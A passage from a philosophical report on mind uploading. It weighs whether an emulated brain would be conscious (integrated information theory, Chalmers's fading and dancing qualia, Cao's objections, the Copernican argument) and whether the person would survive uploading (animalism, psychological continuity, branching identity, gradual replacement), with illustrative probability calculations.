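The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) objects that Block gives no mechanism. He suspects that something below the level of the brain's computations matters, but he can't say what it does for experience or how we would recognise it. The post adds that these lower-level processes may be computations too. In *Computation & Consciousness*, Ruffini makes a similar complaint against Godfrey-Smith and Seth, arguing that the claim "consciousness is not computation" relies on an ambiguity in the word "computation". Perhaps nothing in biology computes if the word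 means what commercial computers do, but many biological processes compute if it means any orderly passing on of small effects.

For someone considering an upload, though, the definition matters less than whether the mechanism has to be physically present. An emulation could calculate the movement of every ion in a brain without any ions moving. A functionalist thinks nothing important would be missing, but Block thinks something might be. We have to extrapolate from ourselves, either from our computations or from the mechanisms underneath them, and he gives each basis a 50 percent probability of being the right one. Extrapolating from computations makes clever machines stronger candidates for consciousness than simple animals such as insects, while extrapolating from mechanisms does the opposite.

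### Integrated information

A computer might also be conscious for reasons that have nothing to do with the computations it runs. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, whose author already doubted computational functionalism before reading Seth, mostly bases the possibility of conscious AI on other views. This position is compatible with theories on which consciousness depends on the hardware, whether or not the hardware is alive.

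Integrated information theory (IIT), devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is the best known of them. According to IIT, consciousness is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects within a physical system. The parts have to affect one another so that the whole does something they wouldn't do separately. Φ (phi) measures how much the system would lose if it were cut where the cut does the least damage.

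Two switches, A and B, can give a much simplified illustration of the idea. Each is on or off and updates once a second. Suppose that each keeps its own previous state. Together, their present states determine their next states completely, which is 2 bits of information. If you cut the connection between them and look at each alone, you still get 1 bit from A and 1 bit from B. The cut loses nothing, so the pair isn't integrated. Now suppose that each switch takes the other's previous state. The pair's present states still determine its next states completely, but knowing only one switch's present state doesn't help you predict that switch's next state, so the cut loses both bits.

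As Seth explains, IIT implies that a network in which signals only travel forwards would have no consciousness, while one with the right physical feedback would have some, whatever it is made of. An upload's simulated neurons would have plenty of feedback, but IIT applies to the physical transistors that run the program, not to the program itself. In an ordinary computer, a few circuits fetch numbers from memory, change them and put them back, and the same circuits do the work of many neurons in turn. Findlay and colleagues (2024) analysed a small model computer that simulated another system perfectly, and found that the two could behave identically while IIT assigned them very different kinds and amounts of consciousness. If engineers instead built a separate physical unit for each neuron and connected the units as the brain connects neurons, the machine could be conscious according to IIT.

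Tononi's theory may well be wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that it implies a big enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human being, even if the grid did nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this, but most people would take it as a reason to reject the theory. Another difficulty is that an upload's reports about its experience would be no evidence for or against IIT, because its program would make it complain of a toothache whether or not its chips were integrated.

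### Three ways to rebuild a brain

None of these views requires carbon. The table applies them to an upload on an ordinary computer, hardware that physically imitates neurons, and engineered living tissue, assuming that each accurately copies the person's brain.

| What consciousness requires | Ordinary upload | Neuron-like hardware | Artificial living tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal powers like the brain's | No | Unknown, as nobody has identified the powers | Probably |
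| A living, self-maintaining system | No | Only if the hardware is alive in the relevant sense | Probably |
| Electrochemical mechanisms | No | Only if it signals chemically as well as electrically | Yes, if it signals as neurons do |
| Integrated physical causes | Little or none | Yes, with the right connections | Yes, with the right connections |

All four views count against an upload on an ordinary computer being conscious, but they aren't four independent pieces of evidence. They disagree about what consciousness requires, so they can't all be right, and a functionalist rejects them all.

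These views differ on whether neuron-like hardware could be conscious. Some existing neuromorphic chips send pulses as neurons do, or use continuous voltages instead of 1s and 0s. A large one with brain-like feedback might meet IIT's conditions for consciousness. Seth's stronger view would rule it out because it doesn't rebuild itself, and Block's hypothesis would rule out a chip without chemical signals. Biological computationalism falls in between. It is the proposal, described in Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, that the brain's computing is inseparable from its mixture of discrete events and continuous physical processes, and from its limited energy supply. On that view, a conscious machine would need a different kind of hardware, and more intelligent software wouldn't help.

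On these arguments, artificial living tissue is the most promising new substrate for a mind, but a dish of cells can be alive without being conscious, and tissue with the wrong connections wouldn't carry the original person's memories. There may also be no clear boundary between tissue and machine. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered materials make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

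How an upload might fail also depends on which view is right. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes the claim that computers will never match the abilities of conscious animals from the claim that they could match them and still feel nothing. If biology is needed for the behaviour, the first volunteers' uploads would be confused, slow or strange, and people would notice. But if biology is needed only for the experience, as Searle thought, people might never discover the failure, as Agar warned.

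## Arguments that the right organisation is enough

The best-known argument for functionalism is based on a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons with chips, one at a time, and she goes on describing her headaches exactly as before. If experience needs living tissue, she must lose hers at some point during the replacement. Functionalists who use this argument ask when she would lose it and what losing it would be like.

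Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses this kind of case to defend a "principle of organizational invariance". (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) According to the principle, two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A description of this organisation lists a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs, but not what the parts are made of. For the principle to apply, the description must be detailed enough to fix everything the systems are disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description probably is. His claim is about the laws of nature in our world, and he accepts that a silicon copy without experience is conceivable.

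### Fading qualia

Chalmers assumes that the principle is false and tries to derive something absurd.

1. Suppose there could be a silicon copy of him, called Robot, with exactly his organisation but no experience.
2. A surgeon could turn him into a copy of Robot by gradual replacement. Tiny converters around the first chip translate the incoming electrical and chemical signals for it and translate its output back, so the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before.
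3. She replaces a neighbouring neuron and removes the converters between the two chips, which can now communicate digitally. The patch of silicon grows until no neurons are left.
4. His experience must either vanish suddenly at some step or fade over many steps.
5. Sudden loss and fading are both so implausible that Robot is probably conscious after all.

Sudden loss would mean that one neuron made the difference between rich visual experience and none. The surgeon could switch between the neuron and its chip and turn the patient's visual experience on and off. If she replaced the neuron in pieces, replacing a few molecules would be enough to end the experience. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law works like this. Small causes can have huge effects in a chaotic system, but causes of intermediate size still have intermediate effects.

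Experience might instead fade. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the series and watching a basketball game. Joe raves about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, because his organisation is the same as Chalmers's. But he experiences only a tepid pink and the mildest twinge. Joe is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers sees little reason to think such a person is possible. Experience does fade when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it, and drowsy people don't insist that they are wide awake. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't.

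Searle imagined a worse case, in which the patient notices that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly say that she sees a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in her brain could correspond to her horror, because her remaining neurons are doing what they would have done without the chips, and Searle can hardly think that the chips are producing her new belief that she is going blind.

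If this argument works, it applies to much more than silicon. A surgeon could replace the neurons with tiny people who follow instructions. They could then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one person did all the work. The result is something like Searle's Chinese room, and Chalmers accepts that the system would be conscious, though the person inside needn't share its experiences. Some readers will take this as a reason to doubt the argument.

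### Dancing qualia

The chips might also produce a different kind of experience, so that the patient sees blue where she used to see red. Joe's case doesn't rule this out, because someone whose colours had shifted could still be right about how vivid they were and which ones differed from each other. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument against this possibility.

He imagines stopping the replacement at 10 percent, 20 percent and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so some pair of neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. He then imagines building a silicon version of the tenth of the brain that separates those stages and installing it beside the living tissue as a backup, with a switch between them. If someone flips the switch while the patient looks at an apple, her experience changes from red to blue. If they flip it repeatedly, the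 colours dance before her eyes. But she notices nothing, because her attention, her memory and everything she is disposed to say are the same as they would have been without the switch.

Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading, because the change is large and sudden and she is paying full attention. He adds that the molecules in everyone's brain change constantly while the cells keep doing the same job. If a change of material could alter experience without anyone noticing, our own experience of colour might be switching back and forth now.

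Chalmers admits that the argument has some gaps. It doesn't rule out very slight differences in shade, or the possibility that running at a different speed has an effect. The switched part also has to be fairly small, or switching it might create a new person, who would have no change to notice.

### Would she notice?

In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) objects that introspection could miss a real change in experience. He finds it "not at all absurd" that the patient would fail to notice a difference if the signals reaching the front of the brain stayed exactly the same.

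He seems right that this is possible. Chalmers assumes that the organisation stays the same, which guarantees that the patient will report no change, whether or not her experience survives. So the argument also needs the premise that a rational and attentive person would notice a large change. People learn this from cases like dimming lights, where the brain's processing changes along with the experience. Nobody has observed what happens to experience when a surgeon replaces the brain's material but keeps all its processing the same, so our success at noticing ordinary changes is weak evidence about what would happen.

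A sceptic already distrusts Robot when it claims to be conscious, and Joe says the same things for the same functional reasons, so it is unclear why the sceptic should trust Joe. Chalmers can answer that Joe is at least conscious, so he could get his own experience right. But if organisation determines judgement but not experience, being a little conscious won't help Joe judge any better. Danaher, who leans towards functionalism, suspects in his essay for IEET that the case against fading may presuppose the view it is supposed to support.

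Functionalists can reply that if we deny the premise and accept that experience can change enormously without affecting any thought, none of us can be confident that yesterday's red looked like today's. Chalmers claims only that such a change is less plausible than organizational invariance, and a commenter on Schwitzgebel's post defends him by noting that he never called dancing qualia a contradiction. The arguments should be much more persuasive to someone who trusts introspection than to someone who suspects that it only tracks processing.

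### Could anything replace a neuron?

The argument so far depends on the chip doing everything the neuron did. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that nothing very different from a neuron could do this, because the brain's metabolism and information processing are so entangled that a replacement would have to reproduce much more than electrical pulses.

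Nitric oxide, the gas that Seth also discusses, is only one difficulty with replacing neurons with chips. A neuron's input branches can fire and release chemicals locally without affecting the rest of the cell, so the whole neuron may not be the right unit to replace. Neurons also change with use, so a chip would have to change its responses in the same way. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal. Astrocytes, long regarded as mere support cells, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including startle responses.

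Cao also compares a silicon duplicate of the brain to a green one. The brain's greyish-pink colour plays no part in what it does, but a green duplicate is probably impossible under our laws of nature, because probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. A silicon duplicate may be impossible for the same reason.

Chalmers anticipated the objection and answered that if silicon can't do a neuron's job, silicon systems are irrelevant to his principle. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with organizational invariance. The philosopher Mogensen also agrees in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, noting that perhaps only neurons, glia and similar materials can realise the organization that consciousness needs. But this answer doesn't help someone who wants to upload, because even if any perfect functional copy of her would be conscious, it might be impossible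 to make one from chips.

Consciousness probably doesn't need a perfect copy of the brain. A person stays conscious when coffee changes how her neurons respond to adenosine, and when some of her neurons die. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, suggests that the brain's extra complexity might limit which algorithms would be enough without ruling out digital minds. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's comparison with a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. If the patterns that matter for consciousness also persist while the details change, an emulation could leave out a great deal. Cao doubts that the brain has such patterns, and nobody has found the level of detail an emulation would need.

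This answer also weakens the original argument. An approximate copy might behave differently from the patient, so Chalmers could no longer claim that she would judge and report everything exactly as before.

An emulation of the whole brain needn't exchange real chemicals with living cells, so it might simulate the molecules too. Cao replies that simulating even a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. Simulating a whole brain at that level of detail might be impossible in the time and space available. An emulation could run slowly in an equally slow virtual world, but it couldn't hold a normal conversation with anyone outside.

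Cao is more open to replacing narrow abilities, because they depend on fewer of the brain's properties. A memory prosthesis could therefore work even if a complete upload never did.

### The Copernican argument

The philosophers Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a 2026 draft, accept Cao's point about neurons but still think that consciousness can arise in very different materials. They argue from aliens:

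1. Over its history, the universe contains at least a thousand species with sophisticated behaviour.
2. Those species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species made of different materials are conscious.
4. So consciousness doesn't require our particular material.

Pober and Schwitzgebel define sophisticated behaviour as complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whatever goes on inside. A thousand such species would be only one per billion galaxies, and the median in a survey of scientific estimates was above one technological civilisation per galaxy. They support the second premise with evidence from chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a set of twenty amino acids, but the same elements allow about 10⁵⁴ possible sets, and a partial search found thousands that seem as good as ours in some respects. In sulphuric acid, silicon could also serve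 functions that oxygen or nitrogen serves in us. They accept that life with a silicon backbone instead of a carbon one is almost certainly impossible.

The third premise relies on the Copernican Principle of Consciousness, according to which we should assume, until we learn otherwise, that humans aren't specially privileged among behaviourally sophisticated beings. The analogy is with Copernicus, who moved the Earth out of the centre of the universe. If only 2 percent of such species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. If 20 percent are, then two hundred of the thousand are conscious, and it would be odd if they all happened to share our chemistry.

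A sceptic can reply that only conscious beings ask why they are conscious, so we shouldn't be surprised that our species is one of the conscious ones. That removes some of the surprise, but it gives no reason to think that the other species feel nothing. The principle is only a default, and good evidence that consciousness needs our chemistry would override it.

The bigger problem for someone considering uploading is that every species in the argument evolved and is presumably alive, so Seth could accept the conclusion and still hold that consciousness requires a living system. Pober and Schwitzgebel answer that nobody has given clear positive grounds for strictly requiring self-maintenance or metabolism. They also limit their conclusion to consciousness of some sort, and allow that humanlike consciousness might need something very like a human brain. This limit matters for uploading because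 people who upload presumably want to go on having human experiences.

Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and that aliens give us no such reason for chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we stop assuming that consciousness requires the material we're made of, we need a reason to exclude any other material that can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. They disagree about which side has to produce evidence, so learning more about aliens wouldn't settle the dispute.

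In an earlier paper, *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober withdraw the favourable default from machines designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness. A chatbot trained on someone's diary is a mimic of this kind, but an upload, which copies the brain's inner workings, probably isn't.

### Testing chips in living brains

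Schneider has proposed a test in which surgeons temporarily use a chip to replace a part of an awake patient's brain that contributes to consciousness. The patient then tells them whether any of her experience has gone. If every chip of a certain type causes a loss, that type probably can't support consciousness. If patients report no loss, Schneider takes this as some evidence that it can.

A perfect functional duplicate would give the same reports with or without consciousness, so its reports cannot show whether it is conscious. Chalmers says running the experiment with his switch would be pointless, since we already know he would report no change.

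An example with made-up numbers shows how this limits the test. Suppose you think there is a 0.5 chance that the chip supports experience. If it matches the tissue perfectly, the patient will report no change either way, so your estimate should stay at 0.5. Now suppose the match is imperfect and, if she lost experience, there is a 0.6 chance that whatever the chip lacks would also disturb her reports. If a patient who keeps her experience always reports no change, that report raises the probability to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.71. The more closely the chip matches the tissue, the less anyone can learn from her report. Putting the tissue back and asking her to remember doesn't help, because her memories would come from the same signals.

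The same problem affects theories of consciousness. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) sets out a "Substitution Argument", in which someone replaces a system with another that computes the same function. If a theory's verdict on whether the system is conscious changes, the reports that scientists would use to check it stay the same. If no such replacement ever changes the verdict, it depends only on behaviour, and the paper calls the theory trivial.

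Partial replacement could still teach us a lot, mainly when it goes wrong. Suppose a patient with a chip in her visual cortex sorts red cards from green ones but says she sees nothing. The chip would be processing colour well enough for sorting but missing something that her reports depend on. Engineers could add sensitivity to nitric oxide, or more exact timing, and find out which change brought her sight back.

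Researchers could also compare materials. Suppose digital chips and patches of lab-grown neurons performed equally well on every other measure, but only patients with the chips kept reporting a loss. This would be some evidence that the material matters. A functionalist would look for an unmeasured difference in function, and might find one.

If fairly simple chips kept whole brain regions working for years, neurons would be easier to replace than Cao thinks.

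In his forthcoming book *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel predicts that people will build thousands or millions of disputably conscious AI systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious. The same could happen with uploads.

### Five levels of description

In a September 2026 survey, Chandaria, Seth and colleagues offer a way to reason while theories of consciousness still conflict. They start from the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. For a computer that sorts names, these are what it does, the steps it follows and the hardware that carries them out. Each level leaves out detail that the next one includes. The disagreement about consciousness is then about how much detail a description can leave out and still include what determines experience.

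Chandaria and colleagues extend Marr's scheme to five levels, running from behaviour to the interaction between an organism and its surroundings. They treat views that require a certain material, such as Block's, as extra limits on what could realise the organisation at a given level, rather than as a separate level.

To assess a system, a user of their model estimates how likely each level is to be the critical one, then judges from various indicators whether the system has the right organisation at each level. The result is an average of these judgements, weighted by how likely each level is to be critical. The model gives sensible answers for a human and a thermostat. For current language models, its illustrative assessments range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions.

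Chandaria and colleagues warn that this range for the probability of consciousness isn't empirically established. They chose the assumptions to show how much the answer varies, so the midpoint isn't a good estimate either. The range does show that a person's theory of consciousness can matter as much as how she reads the evidence about the machine, so two people could agree on every fact about how a language model works and still reach very different answers.

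Uploads raise the same problem. The table's descriptions of the levels follow Chandaria and colleagues. The last two columns are this report's own illustration, not their assessment, and concern an accurate upload with a simulated body, running on an ordinary computer.

| Level | A view on which it is critical | Does the upload have the right organisation? | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|---|---|
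| Behaviour | Behaviourism, which equates mental states with dispositions to behave | Yes, it responds as the person would | 1 |
| Computation | Computational functionalism | Very probably, if the scan captured enough | 0.9 |
| Physical cause and effect within the system | Integrated information theory | Probably not, since a few circuits do the work of many neurons | 0.1 |
| The living organism | Seth's biological naturalism | It simulates a living body, but the computer doesn't maintain itself | 0.05 |
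| The organism and its surroundings | Enactivism, which ties the mind to an organism's active dealings with the world | It interacts with a world, but not as a living organism | 0.05 |

Suppose a functionalist gives the five levels, from top to bottom, weights of 0.05, 0.75, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Her probability that the upload is conscious is 0.05 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.74. Someone drawn to biological naturalism might accept the same figures for the upload (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05) but use weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, and would get 0.145.

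This difference would affect whether they should upload. In the earlier calculation, a conscious upload had a 0.4 chance of being the same person and, if so, a 0.7 chance of a good life. The chance of success is therefore about 0.21 for the functionalist and about 0.04 for the other person. If both have 40 years left to live, are risk-neutral and assign failure a value of zero, they should upload only if the chance of success is at least 0.1, so only the functionalist should.

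Better hardware would narrow the gap. Suppose engineers gave each neuron its own physical unit and connected the units as the brain does, and suppose this raised the chance at the third level from 0.1 to 0.8. The functionalist's probability of consciousness would rise from 0.74 to 0.81, and the sceptic's from 0.145 to 0.285. Even a convinced functionalist has some reason to prefer this hardware, if she can afford it, in case she is wrong about computation.

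### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 about computer systems with subjective experience. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

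| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone ever create one? | 73% |
| By 2030? | 20% |
| By 2040? | 40% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2100? | 65% |

In their forecasts by date, participants were asked to count only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. They thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to support experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to be AI systems based on machine learning.

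Caviola and Saad recruited participants through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and they warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median probability given for a digital mind by 2040 varied by profession, from about 50 percent among digital-minds researchers and AI specialists to 35 percent among the philosophers and other academics and 15 percent among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven. Caviola and Saad also cite a larger survey, in which the median respondent among both AI researchers and the American public gave 2050 as the date by which an AI system with subjective experience was as likely as not to exist.

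The 90 percent figure shows that many people who have thought about digital minds find them possible, but it adds little independent evidence that they are possible. Participants who explained their answers often appealed to functional organisation, and their arguments included gradual replacement. Anyone who has already weighed those arguments would count them twice by also deferring to the survey.

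## Whether the person would survive the change

A functionalist who is sure that her upload would be conscious could still refuse the scan, because the upload might not be her. The earlier calculation accounted for this separately, with a 0.4 chance that a conscious upload would be the same person. Would a conscious upload that remembers her childhood and laughs at the same jokes be her?

The word "same" can mean exactly similar, or it can mean one and the same thing. Philosophers call the first qualitative identity and the second numerical identity. Two copies of this morning's newspaper are qualitatively identical, but they are numerically two things. A woman of eighty is very unlike the girl she was at eight, but she is numerically the same person. A perfect copy of the woman would be far more similar to her than that girl was, but might still be somebody else.

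In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson uses two imaginary societies to show how hard it is for believers in uploading to distinguish bringing a person back from making a replica. Both societies own a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died in 1951. The British society wants to question a replica, because its members feel that Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract foreign visitors. But both would load the same data into the same kind of computer. If that is enough to bring Wittgenstein back, the British society can't make a mere replica of him.

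### An animal, a brain or a mental life

Olson is the best-known defender of animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism. When you look in a mirror, you see an animal. It has a working brain and presumably thinks, so if you were something else, there would be two thinkers in your chair. An animal is also a material thing, and Olson argues that no material thing can travel as pure information, just as you can't send a dog by telegraph. A scan might kill the animal or leave it unharmed, but it wouldn't move the animal into a computer. Nor could anyone truthfully say that a computer used to be an embryo. On this view, no upload is one of us, however much it resembles us.

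The usual objection to surviving an upload is that a person can't outlive her brain. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, the philosopher Clas Weber imagines surgeons who remove and destroy every part of a person except her brain, which they keep working normally. Her thoughts go on, so it is hard to deny that she does too, although most people would say the organism has gone. (Some animalists reply that the organism survives as a bare brain.) This leads many philosophers to think that a person lasts as long as her brain exists and supports her mental life, which Weber calls arguably the standard view. On this view, an upload with her memories would not be her, because her brain would not be supporting them.

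Defenders of psychological continuity think a later person is you if her memories, plans and character depend on yours through an unbroken chain of causes, whether your brain or something else carries that chain. After all, people who hope to survive an operation want their mental lives to continue, and the brain seems to matter to them only because it makes that possible.

Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, defends this view with the case of a patient who has hours to live after a car crash. Her doctors can upload her mind to a supercomputer that would control a new, brainless body, or attempt a dangerous transplant of her brain into such a body. Taveira recommends the upload. But a patient unsure about identity would have a reason to prefer the transplant, because it would save her on either the same-brain or the psychological view, while the upload would save her only on the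 psychological view. (On most versions of animalism, neither would save her.) If she gave the psychological view a 0.6 chance of being right and the same-brain view 0.4, and the upload was certain to work, the transplant would give her a better chance of survival as long as it succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

### When two people have the same claim

The psychological view runs into trouble when the scan leaves the original alive. Chalmers imagines that Dave has such a scan, so that there are now two conscious people, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and still owns Dave's house. From this Chalmers builds an argument for pessimism:

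1. If the original brain survives the scan, DigiDave isn't Dave.
2. If DigiDave isn't Dave in that case, he isn't Dave when the scan destroys the brain.
3. So Dave doesn't survive a destructive scan.

The second premise is plausible because killing BioDave does nothing to DigiDave, and it would be strange if a death in another room turned DigiDave into Dave.

A defender of psychological continuity can't easily accept the first premise, because DigiDave's memories and character come from Dave's. She also can't say that both men are Dave. If Dave were both BioDave and DigiDave, then BioDave would be DigiDave, but he isn't, since one of them can be asleep while the other is awake.

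The most common reply is that psychological continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. But as Olson points out, Dave would then cease to exist if he were copied by a scan that did him no physical harm, because two people would be continuous with him afterwards and neither would be him. It can't be right that you would be replaced by someone new if Martians were copying your brain now without your knowledge. A defender could add that when one of the two keeps the original body, that one is the survivor. This fits what most people would say, but it makes bodily continuity decisive in one case after dismissing it in all the others.

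Closest-continuer theorists hold that Dave survives as whoever most closely continues him afterwards, which is BioDave if he is alive and DigiDave if he isn't. They must accept that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to somebody else, namely BioDave.

### Parfit and branching identity

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care less about whether the later person is the same one. He imagined that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into the body of a different brother, and that both patients wake up with his memories. If only one half had survived, most people would say that he had survived with it. He thought the second success can't make the outcome as bad as death, because nothing is missing from his relation to either patient. Yet he can't be identical to both of them. He concluded that what matters in survival is psychological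 continuity and connectedness, rather than identity. One person can have this relation to two successors. Parfit thought that it matters whatever causes it, so Dave's relation to an upload could contain everything that matters in survival even if the upload isn't Dave.

Olson tests this by imagining that criminals kidnap him. They will scan him without harming him and then torture either the man who keeps his body or the new computer person, and they let him choose which. If uploading kept what matters, a selfish man should be indifferent. Olson is sure he would save the man with his body, and most readers would probably do the same. But he admits he may be wrong about his own interests. Every human so far has had exactly one future body, so our instincts about whom to protect have never been tested on a case with two. He returned to the issue in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022),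 where he asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it couldn't move us to a computer.

Others accept that a person can branch. In "Uploading and Branching Identity" (2015), Michael Cerullo argues that consciousness continues wherever the psychological structure does, even in several places at once. Dave would continue as both BioDave and DigiDave, and neither would be more Dave than the other. Wiley and Koene also reject the assumption that the biological original has a better claim to being the same person. This view avoids the problems of the fatal scan and the Martians, but its defenders need to answer the point about logic.

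One answer is that there were two people all along. Olson explains how two people could share a life up to the scan, as two railway lines can share a track before they diverge. This works if people extend through time as railway lines extend through space, so that Dave's life before the scan is a part of both men. But then the number of people sitting in Dave's chair last year depends on whether anyone copies him next year. Supporters of branching can instead say that Dave continues as both men without being identical to either, which is close to Parfit's view.

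The table compares the main views, assuming that every device works and every upload is conscious.

| Change | Animalism | Same brain | Psychological continuity without branching | Parfit: does what matters continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | You survive | You survive | You survive | Yes |
| Memory prosthesis | You survive | You survive, since most of the brain remains | You survive | Yes |
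| Gradual replacement of the whole brain | You survive, probably only while the body lives | Disputed | You survive | Yes |
| Destructive scan, one upload | You die | You die | You survive | Yes |
| Destructive scan, two uploads | You die | You die | You cease to exist | Yes, in both |
| Scan that leaves the original alive | You are the original | You are the original | You cease to exist | Yes, in both |
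| Chatbot built from your letters after your death | It isn't you | It isn't you | It isn't you | Hardly at all |

A supporter of branching identity would say that you continue in every upload and also in the original, if the original survives.

### Is a person a pattern?

Some transhumanists try to avoid these problems by saying that a person is a pattern. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes flowing past rocks in a stream, which stays the same while the water changes. A pattern can be in two places and still be one pattern, just as a thousand copies of *Moby-Dick* contain one novel. On this view, BioDave and DigiDave are two instances of one person, and the British and the Austrians each have the real Wittgenstein.

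Schneider rejects the view that a mind is a program. Her chapter with Mandik sets out her argument that a program, like an equation, has no location, causes nothing and never changes, while a mind has thoughts one after another and makes things happen. A mind could at most be a particular *running* of a program, which is a concrete thing. Schneider also uses the example of the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, who has his brain copied to escape a tumour and then wakes up on the operating table, still in his dying body.

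Mandik, by contrast, argues that the person could survive. He points out that much of what we think and want is abstract. Someone can want a sloop without wanting any particular sloop, and seeing red today may feel exactly as it did yesterday. So perhaps a life is like the story of a novel, which survives as long as one copy of the book does.

But this seems to show only that what people think is abstract, not that the thinker is. Michael Hauskeller makes the same point in *My Brain, My Mind, and I* (2012) with the example of two people who read the same book at the same pace, so absorbed that they think of nothing else. Their thoughts match, but they are still two readers. They don't become one person while their thoughts match and two again when one of them reads ahead.

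Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, and that the leading theories of identity are incompatible with this. That may be too strong. A supporter of uploading could say that she is a concrete process that can move from one material to another, as a fire spreads from log to log. She would then have to explain what makes the later process hers. The obvious answer is psychological continuity, but this brings back the problem of branching, because two uploads could both be psychologically continuous with her.

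The pattern view also makes survival less attractive. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that transhumanists who adopt it have to explain why anyone should want to survive as a posthuman. If a person is a pattern and a backup of that pattern exists, it isn't obvious why the person should mind being killed.

### Does going slowly help?

Chalmers bases his argument for optimism on gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It seems very unlikely that any one month's work could end his existence, so he should still be there after 100 months. If replacement over 100 months is safe, it is hard to see why replacement over 100 hours or 100 seconds wouldn't be. In the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, and Dave survives that too. Chalmers adds that if Dave stayed awake throughout, his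 stream of consciousness would be unbroken, which Chalmers considers an extremely strong reason to say that the same person continues.

The argument from gradual replacement leads to the opposite conclusion from the argument about BioDave, so at least one of them must be unsound. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply to the BioDave argument is that Dave branches, and the pessimist's best reply to gradual replacement is that the intermediate stages are essential to survival. He leans towards optimism but is much more confident about gradual replacement.

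Wiley and Koene argue that gradual replacement preserves the person no better than scanning and copying does. They suppose that every method produces a physically identical artificial brain. Replacing all the neurons at once, inside the skull, then differs from scanning and copying mainly in where the new brain is, and a few centimetres should not determine whether someone survives. Sudden replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. If speed doesn't matter either, all three methods preserve the person or none does.

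Weber answers that speed usually goes with something important, though it isn't important in itself. Ordinary things persist partly by causing their own later states. When a mechanic replaces one part of a car, the other parts hold the new one in place and make it work, and it gradually becomes part of the car. If he replaces every part at once, the old car contributes nothing and he has built another car.

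Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as the object's own after three units of time. If someone replaces one part per unit, then after ten units 97 of the 100 parts belong to the object and help to cause what it does next. At five parts per unit the figure is 85, and at ten it is 70. If someone replaces everything at once, the figure is zero.

So slowness can matter, but nobody knows how long a chip needs to become part of a brain. If a chip becomes part of the brain as soon as it starts doing its neuron's work, and that takes a second, surgeons who finished in an afternoon might still be going slowly enough. Weber's answer therefore justifies being wary of instant replacement, but gives little reason to prefer ten years to ten days. He also accepts that there must be either a sharp speed limit or a range of speeds at which the person neither clearly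 survives nor clearly dies.

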